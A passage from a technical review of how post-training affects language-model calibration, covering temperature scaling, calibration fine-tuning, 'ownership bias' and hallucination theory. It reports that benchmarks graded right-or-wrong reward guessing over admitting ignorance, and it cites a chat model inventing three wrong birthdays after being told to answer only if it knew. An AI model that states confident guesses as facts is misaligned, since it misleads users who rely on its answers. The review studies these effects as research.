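Neither of the early experiments made clear how the prompt format affected the result. The first row shows that post-training accounts for about 0.13 of the increase in ECE and the chat template for only 0.03. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

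For the lower rows, the researchers used the unusual method of presenting each of the four options in turn as the answer and asking the model how likely it was to be correct, rather than asking only about the answer the model chose. The four replies did not have to add up to 100%. A model that always replied "86%" would have an ECE of 0.61, the difference between 86% and the 25% of options that are correct. The post-trained models came close to this behaviour, and their stated confidence in the four options added up to far more than 100% on average.

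The researchers then changed who appeared to have given the answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. Models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's part, by 18 percentage points when they stated percentages and 27 when they used phrases. Flattery of the user would have produced the opposite pattern. The researchers call this effect "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats an answer as more likely to be right because it gave that answer itself.

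The ownership effect was almost absent from the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B, with differences of about two points. It was larger in GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI chat model, where the gap was 11 points when the model gave its confidence as a percentage and 22 when it used a phrase. The researchers had no base version of GPT-5.2, so they could not test whether post-training had caused the effect.

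The researchers advise copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be correct. This reduced the error without retraining, mainly by lowering the model's confidence. They saw no clear difference between the method's effect on right and wrong answers.

### Rewards for correct answers and for calibration

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports stated overconfidence after training without human preferences, which suggests that annotators' dislike of hedges is not the only cause. The training used GRPO with rewards from an automatic check of whether the answer was right, and the resulting model's stated confidence was heavily concentrated at the top of the scale. Such a reward ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer is penalized no more when the model is confident than when it is doubtful.

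Including the stated confidence in the reward can reduce overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also used GRPO, but rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalised it in wrong ones. The trained model gave substantially lower confidence to its wrong answers than the original model, which had been confident in most of its wrong answers. Whether reinforcement learning makes models overstate their confidence therefore depends on what the reward measures.

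*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning can only learn from confidence values that the model produces. If a model almost always writes a number above 90%, it can rarely be rewarded for writing 40%. The paper proposes a round of supervised fine-tuning to spread out the stated values before reinforcement learning begins.

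### Where the findings conflict

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than answer probabilities in most of their tests, but in the 2026 Mainz experiments it was worse for all six post-trained models. These results may not conflict, because models in the earlier tests stated their confidence only in the answer they had chosen, while those in the Mainz experiments did so for every option. Including every option favors answer probabilities, which must add up to at most one and so stay low for most wrong options. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask the newer models only about their chosen answers and compare their stated confidence with the probabilities of those answers.

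Later evidence gives less support to the general claim that RLHF models state their confidence well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) accepts that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities, but cites later, broader evaluations that found systematic overconfidence, large effects of the prompt and no method that was always best. The 2023 data already showed signs of these problems. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which was better than 0.445 but still very poor.

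Studies disagree about which stage of training is responsible. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that hedges still outnumbered confident phrases after supervised fine-tuning, and that confident phrases became more common than hedges only after RLHF. In the models that Leng and colleagues trained, stated confidence was already close to its maximum before PPO started. Confidence stated in numbers may behave differently from confidence expressed in phrases, and the models were also fine-tuned on different data. Newer datasets often include text written by earlier chat models, which could pass on those models' confident style before any reinforcement learning.

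*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the stated overconfidence in instruction-tuned models to a small group of internal components, and finds that adjusting only ten of them improves calibration considerably. It suggests comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF versions of the same model to see when these components start inflating confidence. If they already do so after supervised fine-tuning, correcting the reward model would come too late to prevent the problem and could only undo it.

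## Later tests of the temperature repair

Anthropic claimed that the damage to calibration is largely recoverable, based on one temperature and three unnamed evaluations. Other researchers have since tried the same repair on open chat models. A single temperature usually removed more than half of the calibration error when they fitted it on questions similar to the test questions, but often much less when they fitted it on other data.

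### Temperature and the order of answers

When a model chooses between two options, such as "Yes" and "No", raising the temperature can lower the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, because the confidence values stay in the same order. With four options, the order can change slightly.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers fitted a temperature to the confidence that a model stated on medical exam questions after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The best temperature was about 47.9, which turns a stated confidence of 0.90 into 0.51 and 0.99 into 0.52. All the values the model used, from 0.5 to 1, end up between 0.50 and 0.62. The paper concludes that better calibration does not necessarily help a model decline the questions it is likely to get wrong, because that depends on how its confidence ranks the questions.

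High temperatures also degrade the text a model generates. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) asked models to produce samples from given probability distributions. For most models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above it. Anthropic's temperature of 2.5 avoids this problem because it only rescales the probabilities of a few answer letters. A developer could use 2.5 to measure a model's confidence and a lower temperature to generate its replies.

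### One temperature for several tasks

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on every question in two tasks, with the rest spread equally over three other options. It is right 85% of the time on the easier task and 55% of the time on the harder one. The table shows confidence minus accuracy at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Confidence on both tasks | Gap on the easier task | Gap on the harder task |
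|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | −0.22 | +0.08 |
| 3.1 | 0.55 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

A temperature fitted on the easier task leaves the model badly overconfident on the harder one, and a temperature fitted on the harder task makes it underconfident on the easier one. A single temperature works for both tasks if the pretrained model was calibrated on both and post-training sharpened its probabilities by the same factor on each. Anthropic's policies seem to have come close to meeting these conditions on the three evaluations.

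Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested how well a temperature fitted on some question sets works on another. They fitted one for each of four open models, using questions from MMLU, the medical exam set MedMCQA and the science set OpenBookQA. On new questions from the same three sets, the temperatures cut the ECE by 42% to 60%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used for fitting, they cut it by 74% and 44% for two models but only 25% and 12% for the other two.

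In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which shares several authors with the previous paper, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) state more broadly that a fitted temperature generalises poorly. They suggest three possible causes: a single number may be too simple, the fixed model may have no temperature that suits every task, or the fitted value may reflect peculiarities of the questions used to fit it. Their method gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset, and trains the model together with these settings. The training lowers log loss on labelled questions while adjusting the settings to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on other questions. Raising entropy lowers confidence and, on its own, could push it below the calibrated level, so the log loss has to limit this effect. They report particular advantages on unfamiliar kinds of question.

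### A temperature for each token

Stanford researchers published an early outside test in 2024, in *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. Their method, ATS, adds one transformer layer to an already trained chat model. At each position in the text, the layer uses the model's internal state to compute one number that scales the scores of all possible next tokens, so the most probable token stays the same. The correction can be stronger on facts and answers than on ordinary connecting words.

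They trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general collection of instructions with responses written by GPT-4. When the chat model's top token matched the next token of the response, the loss was ordinary log loss. When it did not match, the loss pulled the probabilities towards a uniform distribution. They fitted a single temperature on the same collection for comparison. These are the ECE values for three chat models:

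| Model | Benchmark | Before | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
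| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The Stanford researchers describe this as a 10–50% improvement over the next best method across ECE and Brier score. Their ECE results vary more widely. On TriviaQA, ATS's ECE was 63% lower than the next best method's for Llama-2-7b-Chat, but for Qwen-7b-Chat it was slightly higher than that of vector scaling, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on the same benchmark, the single temperature almost matched ATS on ECE and had a better Brier score, 0.185 against 0.200.

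The single temperature lowered the ECE in all nine cases but removed more than half of it in only one. This test was much harder than Anthropic's because the Stanford researchers fitted the temperature on every token of general responses, and few of those tokens contain answers or facts. A temperature that suits ordinary wording may be far too low for answer letters.

ATS did better with the same unrelated data, which the Stanford researchers take as a sign that ATS does not depend on the task. Some of the improvement may come from a weight in the loss that controls how strongly wrong predictions pull confidence down. Raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. The researchers kept the weight at 0.5 because 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA, so they apparently looked at results on the test benchmarks when choosing the overall level of confidence.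 But even a weight of 0.1 gave a lower ECE on MMLU than the single temperature did.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found the opposite ranking for short written answers. They drew several answers to each question from three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the confidence in each group. A single temperature fitted on calibration questions gave better calibration than ATS and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature can improve the separation here because it changes which answers the model writes.

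Lamb and colleagues argue that ATS fits its temperatures partly to filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the answer as a whole. The two papers also used a single temperature differently, since Lamb and colleagues refitted it for each model and dataset. The papers measured different things as well. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of next-token probabilities from the calibration of answers to questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

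### Calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao and colleagues also asked when further training can restore calibration without lowering accuracy. They blame the overconfidence on "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training tends to push the model's relative preference for it well above 70%. They argue that the same thing happens with answer letters, so the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

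Their theory starts from all the versions of a model that have an ECE of zero. The accuracy of the most accurate one, a*, is the threshold between two regimes:

- **Calibratable:** a model's accuracy is at or below a*, so zero ECE is possible without giving up accuracy.
- **Non-calibratable:** its accuracy is above a*, so its ECE must be greater than zero.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 60%. They compare a model's option probabilities with those of the version that defines the threshold, and call the average difference the target calibration error. They prove that this difference is never smaller than the ECE computed over all options, and that for any accuracy a there is a model for which

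target calibration error ≤ 2 × |a* − a|

The bound implies that, at an accuracy of 50%, some model has an ECE of at most 0.20. The paper acknowledges that a particular model can exceed the bound if its training went badly.

Xiao and colleagues leave finding the threshold for a real network as an open problem, and they infer a model's regime from how it responds to training. A model they call "non-calibratable" can still have zero ECE on its top answers. If it is right on 83% of questions, a developer can achieve this by replacing its confidence in every answer with 0.83, wherever the threshold lies. The theory is therefore more useful for describing what fine-tuning can achieve than for setting a limit on every possible correction.

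For the calibratable regime, they propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions with log loss on the answer letter only. A regularised version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raised accuracy so much that, in their account, the models crossed the threshold. RCFT therefore also penalises miscalibration. It sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest probability and uses the share answered correctly in each bin as the target for the top option. It then penalises the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the targets, and repeats the process as the model changes.

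They trained on 3,000 questions from the three sets they had used for the temperature. The table shows the ECE on top answers for 2,000 new questions from the same sets and for ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Test questions | Before | One temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Same sets | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
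| Vicuna-7B | Same sets | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Olmo2-7B | Same sets | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | Same sets | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models on the familiar sets, and it raised accuracy slightly. On ARC-Challenge, it did far better than the single temperature for Olmo2 and Mistral but slightly worse for the other two. But when Xiao and colleagues counted all the options, as OpenAI's plots do, the single temperature beat CFT for every model on the familiar sets.

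RCFT raised accuracy on the familiar sets by 17 to 23 points, for example from 62% to 83% for Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was about the same as CFT's or slightly lower. The extra gain probably came from learning something specific to the three training sets.

The choice of models limits how far these results apply to RLHF. Three of the four were trained with DPO. Xiao and colleagues list the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it only as Llama 2 fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. They also left out Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B because it was already fairly well calibrated in their tests. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that poor calibration after preference training is universal.

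Xiao and colleagues place preference-trained models mostly in the calibratable regime. The boundary between the regimes depends on accuracy, and extra supervised training moved the models into the non-calibratable regime. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence on Kadavath and colleagues' warning that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that temperature could not repair. However, CFT's lower ECE on top answers shows that a single temperature left some repairable error.

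### The pretrained model as a reference

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. If the pretrained model is well calibrated, its probabilities could replace those answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows why matching the two models' probabilities on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. For example, on a question with four options, the post-trained model might give A a probability of 0.92 and split the rest equally, while the pretrained model gives B the highest probability and A only 0.10. No temperature can lower A below 0.25, so the closest match gives every option 0.25, even though the post-trained model may have switched to A because it had learned the right answer. The paper's method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which both models give the same answer the highest probability.

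*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, published in January 2026, tries to use the other questions as well. The paper compares provisional answers taken from each layer of both models. When the models' final answers agreed, their provisional answers were similar throughout. When the final answers differed, the models usually diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. The paper's method, Dual-Align, matches final probabilities mainly on questions without such a split. On the others, it mainly matches how evenly support for the final answer is spread over the remaining layers.

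The result is still one temperature for the post-trained model. On MMLU, the ECE was:

| Post-trained model | Before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The last column gives the strongest later support for Anthropic's result. A single temperature removed between 78% and 86% of the error when researchers fitted it on labelled questions from the same benchmark. Dual-Align removed nearly as much without labels. A version of Dual-Align that matched only the final probabilities reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.108 to 0.103.

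The gains were smaller for other sizes of Qwen2.5. The ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.094 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.113 to 0.092 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The paper gives two starting values for the 14-billion-parameter model, 0.167 and 0.238. The second matches Gemma's and looks like a copying error.

Dual-Align needs the pretrained model only while fitting the temperature. But it can be no more reliable than that model, and pretrained models are less reliable on some kinds of question than on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Outsiders also cannot use Dual-Align on a commercial chat model if the company keeps the pretrained version private.

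### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0.163 to 0.034, averaged over seven benchmark tasks. The starting model was the version its developers released, after post-training that, according to the paper, ended with GRPO. The fine-tuning used 35,000 examples from the training portions of the same benchmarks. The comparison does not include the pretrained Qwen3-4B.

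They also trained the released model further with GRPO and with DPO on the same data. These were separate runs, so they did not use supervised fine-tuning to repair a model they had trained with reinforcement learning themselves.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
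| With more GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| With DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The abstract nevertheless states that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence.

On four of the tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the other three, which covered school mathematics and trivia, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes". For the written answers, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

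Their detailed results bear on Anthropic's warning. They sorted the released model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten bins by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the bins, while accuracy in those nine rose from 65% to almost 100%. Ranking the answers by confidence therefore still gave a lot of information about their accuracy, but the differences in confidence were in the later decimal places. A high enough temperature could have spread the values out again.

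After DPO, however, accuracy on the mathematics problems was between 93% and 98% in the upper nine bins, with little trend, and AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Changing the temperature cannot restore an order that training has destroyed. GRPO had a smaller effect on a news classification task, where AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.700, and it improved the order on trivia questions. Further preference training or reinforcement learning can therefore cause the damage that Anthropic feared, but only on some tasks.

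The researchers also had the model look up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with lookups from 25% to just 31% for the released model, and from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. A temperature could have given the released model similar control, since it spreads out confidence values that crowd near 0 and 1. But it could not have matched the improvement in how the model ranked questions by confidence. The fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points of accuracy with lookups on 19% of questions, while the released model gained 7.9 points with lookups on 22%.

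The tests used the same seven tasks as the training, so they do not show whether the repair works on new ones. Some released models may not need it. Without any further training, GLM-4-9B had an expected calibration error between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of the four tasks with fixed labels.

### Three meanings of "recoverable"

Under the strictest definition, calibration is recoverable if one temperature repairs it on every task, including tasks the developer has not tested. Anthropic's result on three evaluations is evidence that calibration is recoverable in this sense. The transfer tests on open models support this only partly, because a temperature that worked on one set of questions sometimes removed little of the error on another.

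A fitted correction can also restore calibration by adjusting the model's probabilities for a particular kind of question, without changing the model. The MMLU results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma support this well. To fit the correction, the developer needs either labelled questions of that kind or access to a calibrated pretrained model.

Further training changes the model itself. CFT and the Qwen3-4B experiment both reached a low ECE this way, using thousands of correct answers. Such training can succeed even if RLHF has erased the pretrained model's information about which answers are doubtful, because the new examples can teach it again. Its success is therefore not evidence that the information survived RLHF, as Anthropic's temperature result suggested it had.

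## The GPT-4 plots in theories of hallucination

A chat model might have to lose some calibration to invent fewer facts, though researchers who try to repair its calibration treat the loss as damage. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argued that a model that is calibrated in a certain sense must produce false statements at a certain rate, and reprinted OpenAI's two GPT-4 plots as an illustration. Adam Kalai did this work at Microsoft Research and then moved to OpenAI, where he and others reprinted the plots in 2025 as part of a more general theory.

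### Calibration over facts

A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible. Kalai and Vempala study hallucinations about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. If the training data does not contain this report, a model cannot tell it apart from countless similar false reports. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules a model can learn, so the theory gives no reason to expect errors on them.

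The example also shows how predicting text differs from generating it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that generated whole lunch reports at random would almost always be wrong.

Kalai and Vempala use a different definition of calibration from the one in OpenAI's plots, and it doesn't involve asking the model questions or marking its answers. They take all the statements a model produces without a prompt and group those it gives similar probabilities. The model is calibrated if the average probability in each group matches how often those statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

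They define calibration over facts because calibrated token probabilities can have little to do with truth. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly write gibberish.

### The lower bound on hallucination

Any new text will contain some facts missing from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, estimates their share as the share of training reports whose fact appears only once. If half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that no other report mentions, about half of all new lunch reports will describe lunches that are missing from the training data.

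A calibrated model must therefore devote about half of its lunch reports to unseen lunches. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of these reports will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

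where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the training data contains only true statements, with at most one fact per document, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Suppose there are a million lunch reports, half of them about lunches that appear only once, and a million possible false reports for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 49% of its reports. The minimum falls to 29% with a miscalibration of 0.2, and to zero with 0.5.

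A model could avoid all false reports by repeating only those in its training data. Its miscalibration would be about 0.5, because it would give no probability to the unseen lunches that make up half of new reports. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much stronger in general. They describe a simple calibrated algorithm that mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements, and whose hallucination rate never exceeds the share of facts seen once.

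The bound is weak for facts that the training data repeats. Authors and publishers advertise books and articles in many places, so calibration alone does not force a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may instead come from a model's limited capacity to store so many facts.

### The 2024 caption

Kalai and Vempala write in their caption to the GPT-4 plots that, as their model suggests, "post-training reduces hallucination rates at the cost of increasing calibration error". They add that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the generative calibration they study.

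This caveat is important because Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no useful minimum for multiple-choice questions. With one true option for every three false ones, the third term is 300 × 1/3 = 100, which puts the minimum hallucination rate far below zero for any model. OpenAI's calibration errors of 0.007 and 0.074 also cannot replace the miscalibration term, because they compare confidence with how often answers are correct, while that term is a distance between two distributions over statements. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this distance may be impossible to compute in practice for many models.

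The plots do not measure hallucination either, so the first half of the caption depends on other evidence. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's report that closed-domain hallucinations, which contradict a document the model was given, fell more than open-domain ones. They find this consistent with their theory, because there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors that it can check against the document. But for the same reason, the reduction in closed-domain hallucinations did not have to worsen calibration.

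GPT-4's large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF also fits the caption poorly. TruthfulQA tests popular myths, which appear many times in training text, while the bound concerns facts that appear once. A model can therefore reject a myth without the loss of calibration that the bound describes.

### One threshold and the rescaling test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theory to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They start from a classification problem. A classifier sees an equal mix of valid statements from the training data and randomly chosen errors, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

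error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

When the training data has no pattern to learn, as with strangers' birthdays, the classifier may do little better than chance. Its error is then close to 1/2, so the first term is close to 1. The theory also reproduces the earlier result on facts seen once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

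The calibration term δ compares the share of the model's own output that the model gives a probability above the threshold with the corresponding share of the training text. An auditor could estimate δ by sampling from both and counting the samples above the threshold.

To explain why pretraining should make δ small, Kalai and colleagues multiply every probability above the threshold by a number s and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to one. If a is the model's share above the threshold and b is the training text's share, the log loss changes by

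ln(1 + (s − 1)a) − b ln(s)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is a − b, whose size is δ. For example, if a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, then δ is 0.10 and the slope is positive, so lowering s reduces the loss. The best choice is s = 2/3, which lowers the model's share to 0.50 and the average loss by 0.020. By the reasoning of Błasiok and colleagues, training should already have achieved this reduction if the network can approximate such a simple rescaling.

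A small δ is a modest achievement. A model that gives every possible string the same probability has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues use the two GPT-4 plots as evidence that pretrained models are often calibrated. They contrast these models with post-trained ones, which "may deviate from cross-entropy in favor of reinforcement learning". They note in the caption that the only possible responses were A, B, C and D. The caption no longer mentions a reduction in hallucination.

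### How δ differs from ECE

ECE measures calibration at every level of confidence, while δ measures it at only one threshold, so errors on the same side of that threshold can cancel out in δ. On questions with four options, the threshold is 1/3 because there are three wrong answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.65 on the other half, splits the rest equally among the other options, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. Its average probability above the threshold is 0.80, and the correct answer is above the threshold on 80% of the questions, so δ is zero, even though the ECE on top answers is 0.15.

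A low ECE limits δ. Each question's four probabilities add up to one, so any excess above the threshold has an equal shortfall below it. An ECE over all options counts both and divides by the four predictions per question, so δ can be at most about twice this ECE. If OpenAI counted all options, δ on the questions tested was at most roughly 0.014 for the pretrained GPT-4 and could have been up to 0.15 for the post-trained GPT-4.

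The plot for the pretrained model is therefore good evidence for the claim Kalai and colleagues use it to support, at least on MMLU questions. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended questions, which have far more plausible errors and a far lower threshold.

### "I don't know" and confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, although some writers have concluded that they are inevitable in general. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By their bound, its δ would also have to be large.

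The reverse does not hold, because a large δ can accompany any number of false statements. Suppose people ask about the birthdays of strangers who do not appear in the training data. In similar exchanges in the training text, the reply is a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. Three invented models respond as follows, with a threshold of 1/364:

| Behaviour | False dates | δ |
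|---|---|---|
| Gives a date 90% of the time, with all 365 dates equally likely | 90% | 0 |
| Gives a date 90% of the time, always the same random date for each person | 90% | 0.90 |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 0% | 0.90 |

The model that repeats one date and the model that always declines have the same δ, but only declining prevents false statements. The GPT-4 plot shows overconfidence after post-training, and the model that repeats one date is also overconfident. The test gave GPT-4 no "I don't know" option, so it could not have detected whether GPT-4 had become more likely to decline.

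Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound, without δ, for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer. With four options, the error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could reach. This minimum is the same for calibrated and miscalibrated models, so the theory does not predict that a loss of calibration will lower it on questions like those in OpenAI's plots.

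Sharper probabilities can still reduce errors when a developer samples a model's answers, as in Christiano's example, but the developer can get the same benefit by always choosing a calibrated model's most probable answer.

### Rewards for guessing

The 2025 paper also gives a less favorable account of post-training than the 2024 caption. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but argue that it may make other hallucinations worse. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Training models to do well on these benchmarks therefore encourages guessing.

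As an example, they asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This one case shows that a chat model can guess even when told it may decline to answer, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause the guessing.

If they are right about benchmarks, post-training could both worsen calibration and increase confident false statements, so developers would lose calibration without reducing hallucinations.

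Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering and 0 by declining, so it should decline. They call a model that follows such targets correctly "behaviorally calibrated". It would need to gauge its own confidence, and at a high target it would make few false statements.

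This proposal shows that the claimed trade-off is narrow. Avoiding false statements conflicts with reproducing the distribution of ordinary text, because people state many facts that a model has no way of knowing, but a model that avoids them can still have an accurate sense of which answers are doubtful.

### Calibration over the meanings of answers

Nakkiran and colleagues provide evidence from written answers, which are closer to hallucination than multiple-choice letters are. Their theory is related to the one Kalai uses, and Nakkiran and Kalai had earlier co-written a paper on calibration and loss minimisation, so the agreement between the theories is not independent support for either.

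Nakkiran and colleagues treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer and measure calibration on the model's most probable answer. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when raising or lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence in it, cannot lower the log loss. This adjustment resembles the rescaling by s but allows a different correction at each level of confidence instead of one correction at a single threshold.

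In multiple-choice questions, each meaning has only one wording, the letter, so the plot of the pretrained GPT-4 fits this theory directly. Longer answers are harder to calibrate because a model writes one token at a time. To make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the answer's first word, which requires predicting roughly how the sentence will end. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict good calibration when a base model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing.

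They tested this by adding a small trainable component to five Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the component to predict the model's final answers from a school mathematics problem alone. Where its predictions were accurate, the original model was usually well calibrated. Its predictions were worst when the model reasoned step by step, and the model was also poorly calibrated in that case. The result is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and response style. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet proved parts of their explanation, including the assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement.

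Their theory leaves open whether calibration survives RLHF or DPO, but they state in the abstract that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" it. Their results are less clear-cut. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, but they tended to be underconfident when reasoning step by step on school mathematics problems.

Their best comparison of training stages used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. The researchers gave each version five solved examples and, in separate tests, asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. The result supports the idea that the change from log loss to another objective matters, rather than post-training itself. This idea could not be tested with OpenAI's two plots.

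The comparison measures how well confidence matches accuracy, not whether the DPO version made fewer false statements or declined more often, so it still does not test the trade-off with hallucination. Nakkiran and colleagues also warn that some earlier studies of RLHF used different definitions of confidence, so the results are not directly comparable.

Another of their findings offers little support for the trade-off. Among overconfident models, calibration error had little correlation with accuracy beyond what is mathematically required. When a model's calibration errors are all toward overconfidence, its calibration error cannot exceed its share of wrong answers. If worse calibration generally came with fewer wrong answers, a clearer pattern might have appeared. But this compares many different models, and accuracy on the most common answer gives a model no credit for declining to answer.

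### Testing the trade-off

A direct test would ask a model the same open-ended questions before and after post-training, and record its calibration, its false statements and how often it declined to answer. OpenAI's figure shows only calibration, and only on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Miao and Kearns that examines hallucination, facts seen once in training, and calibration together.

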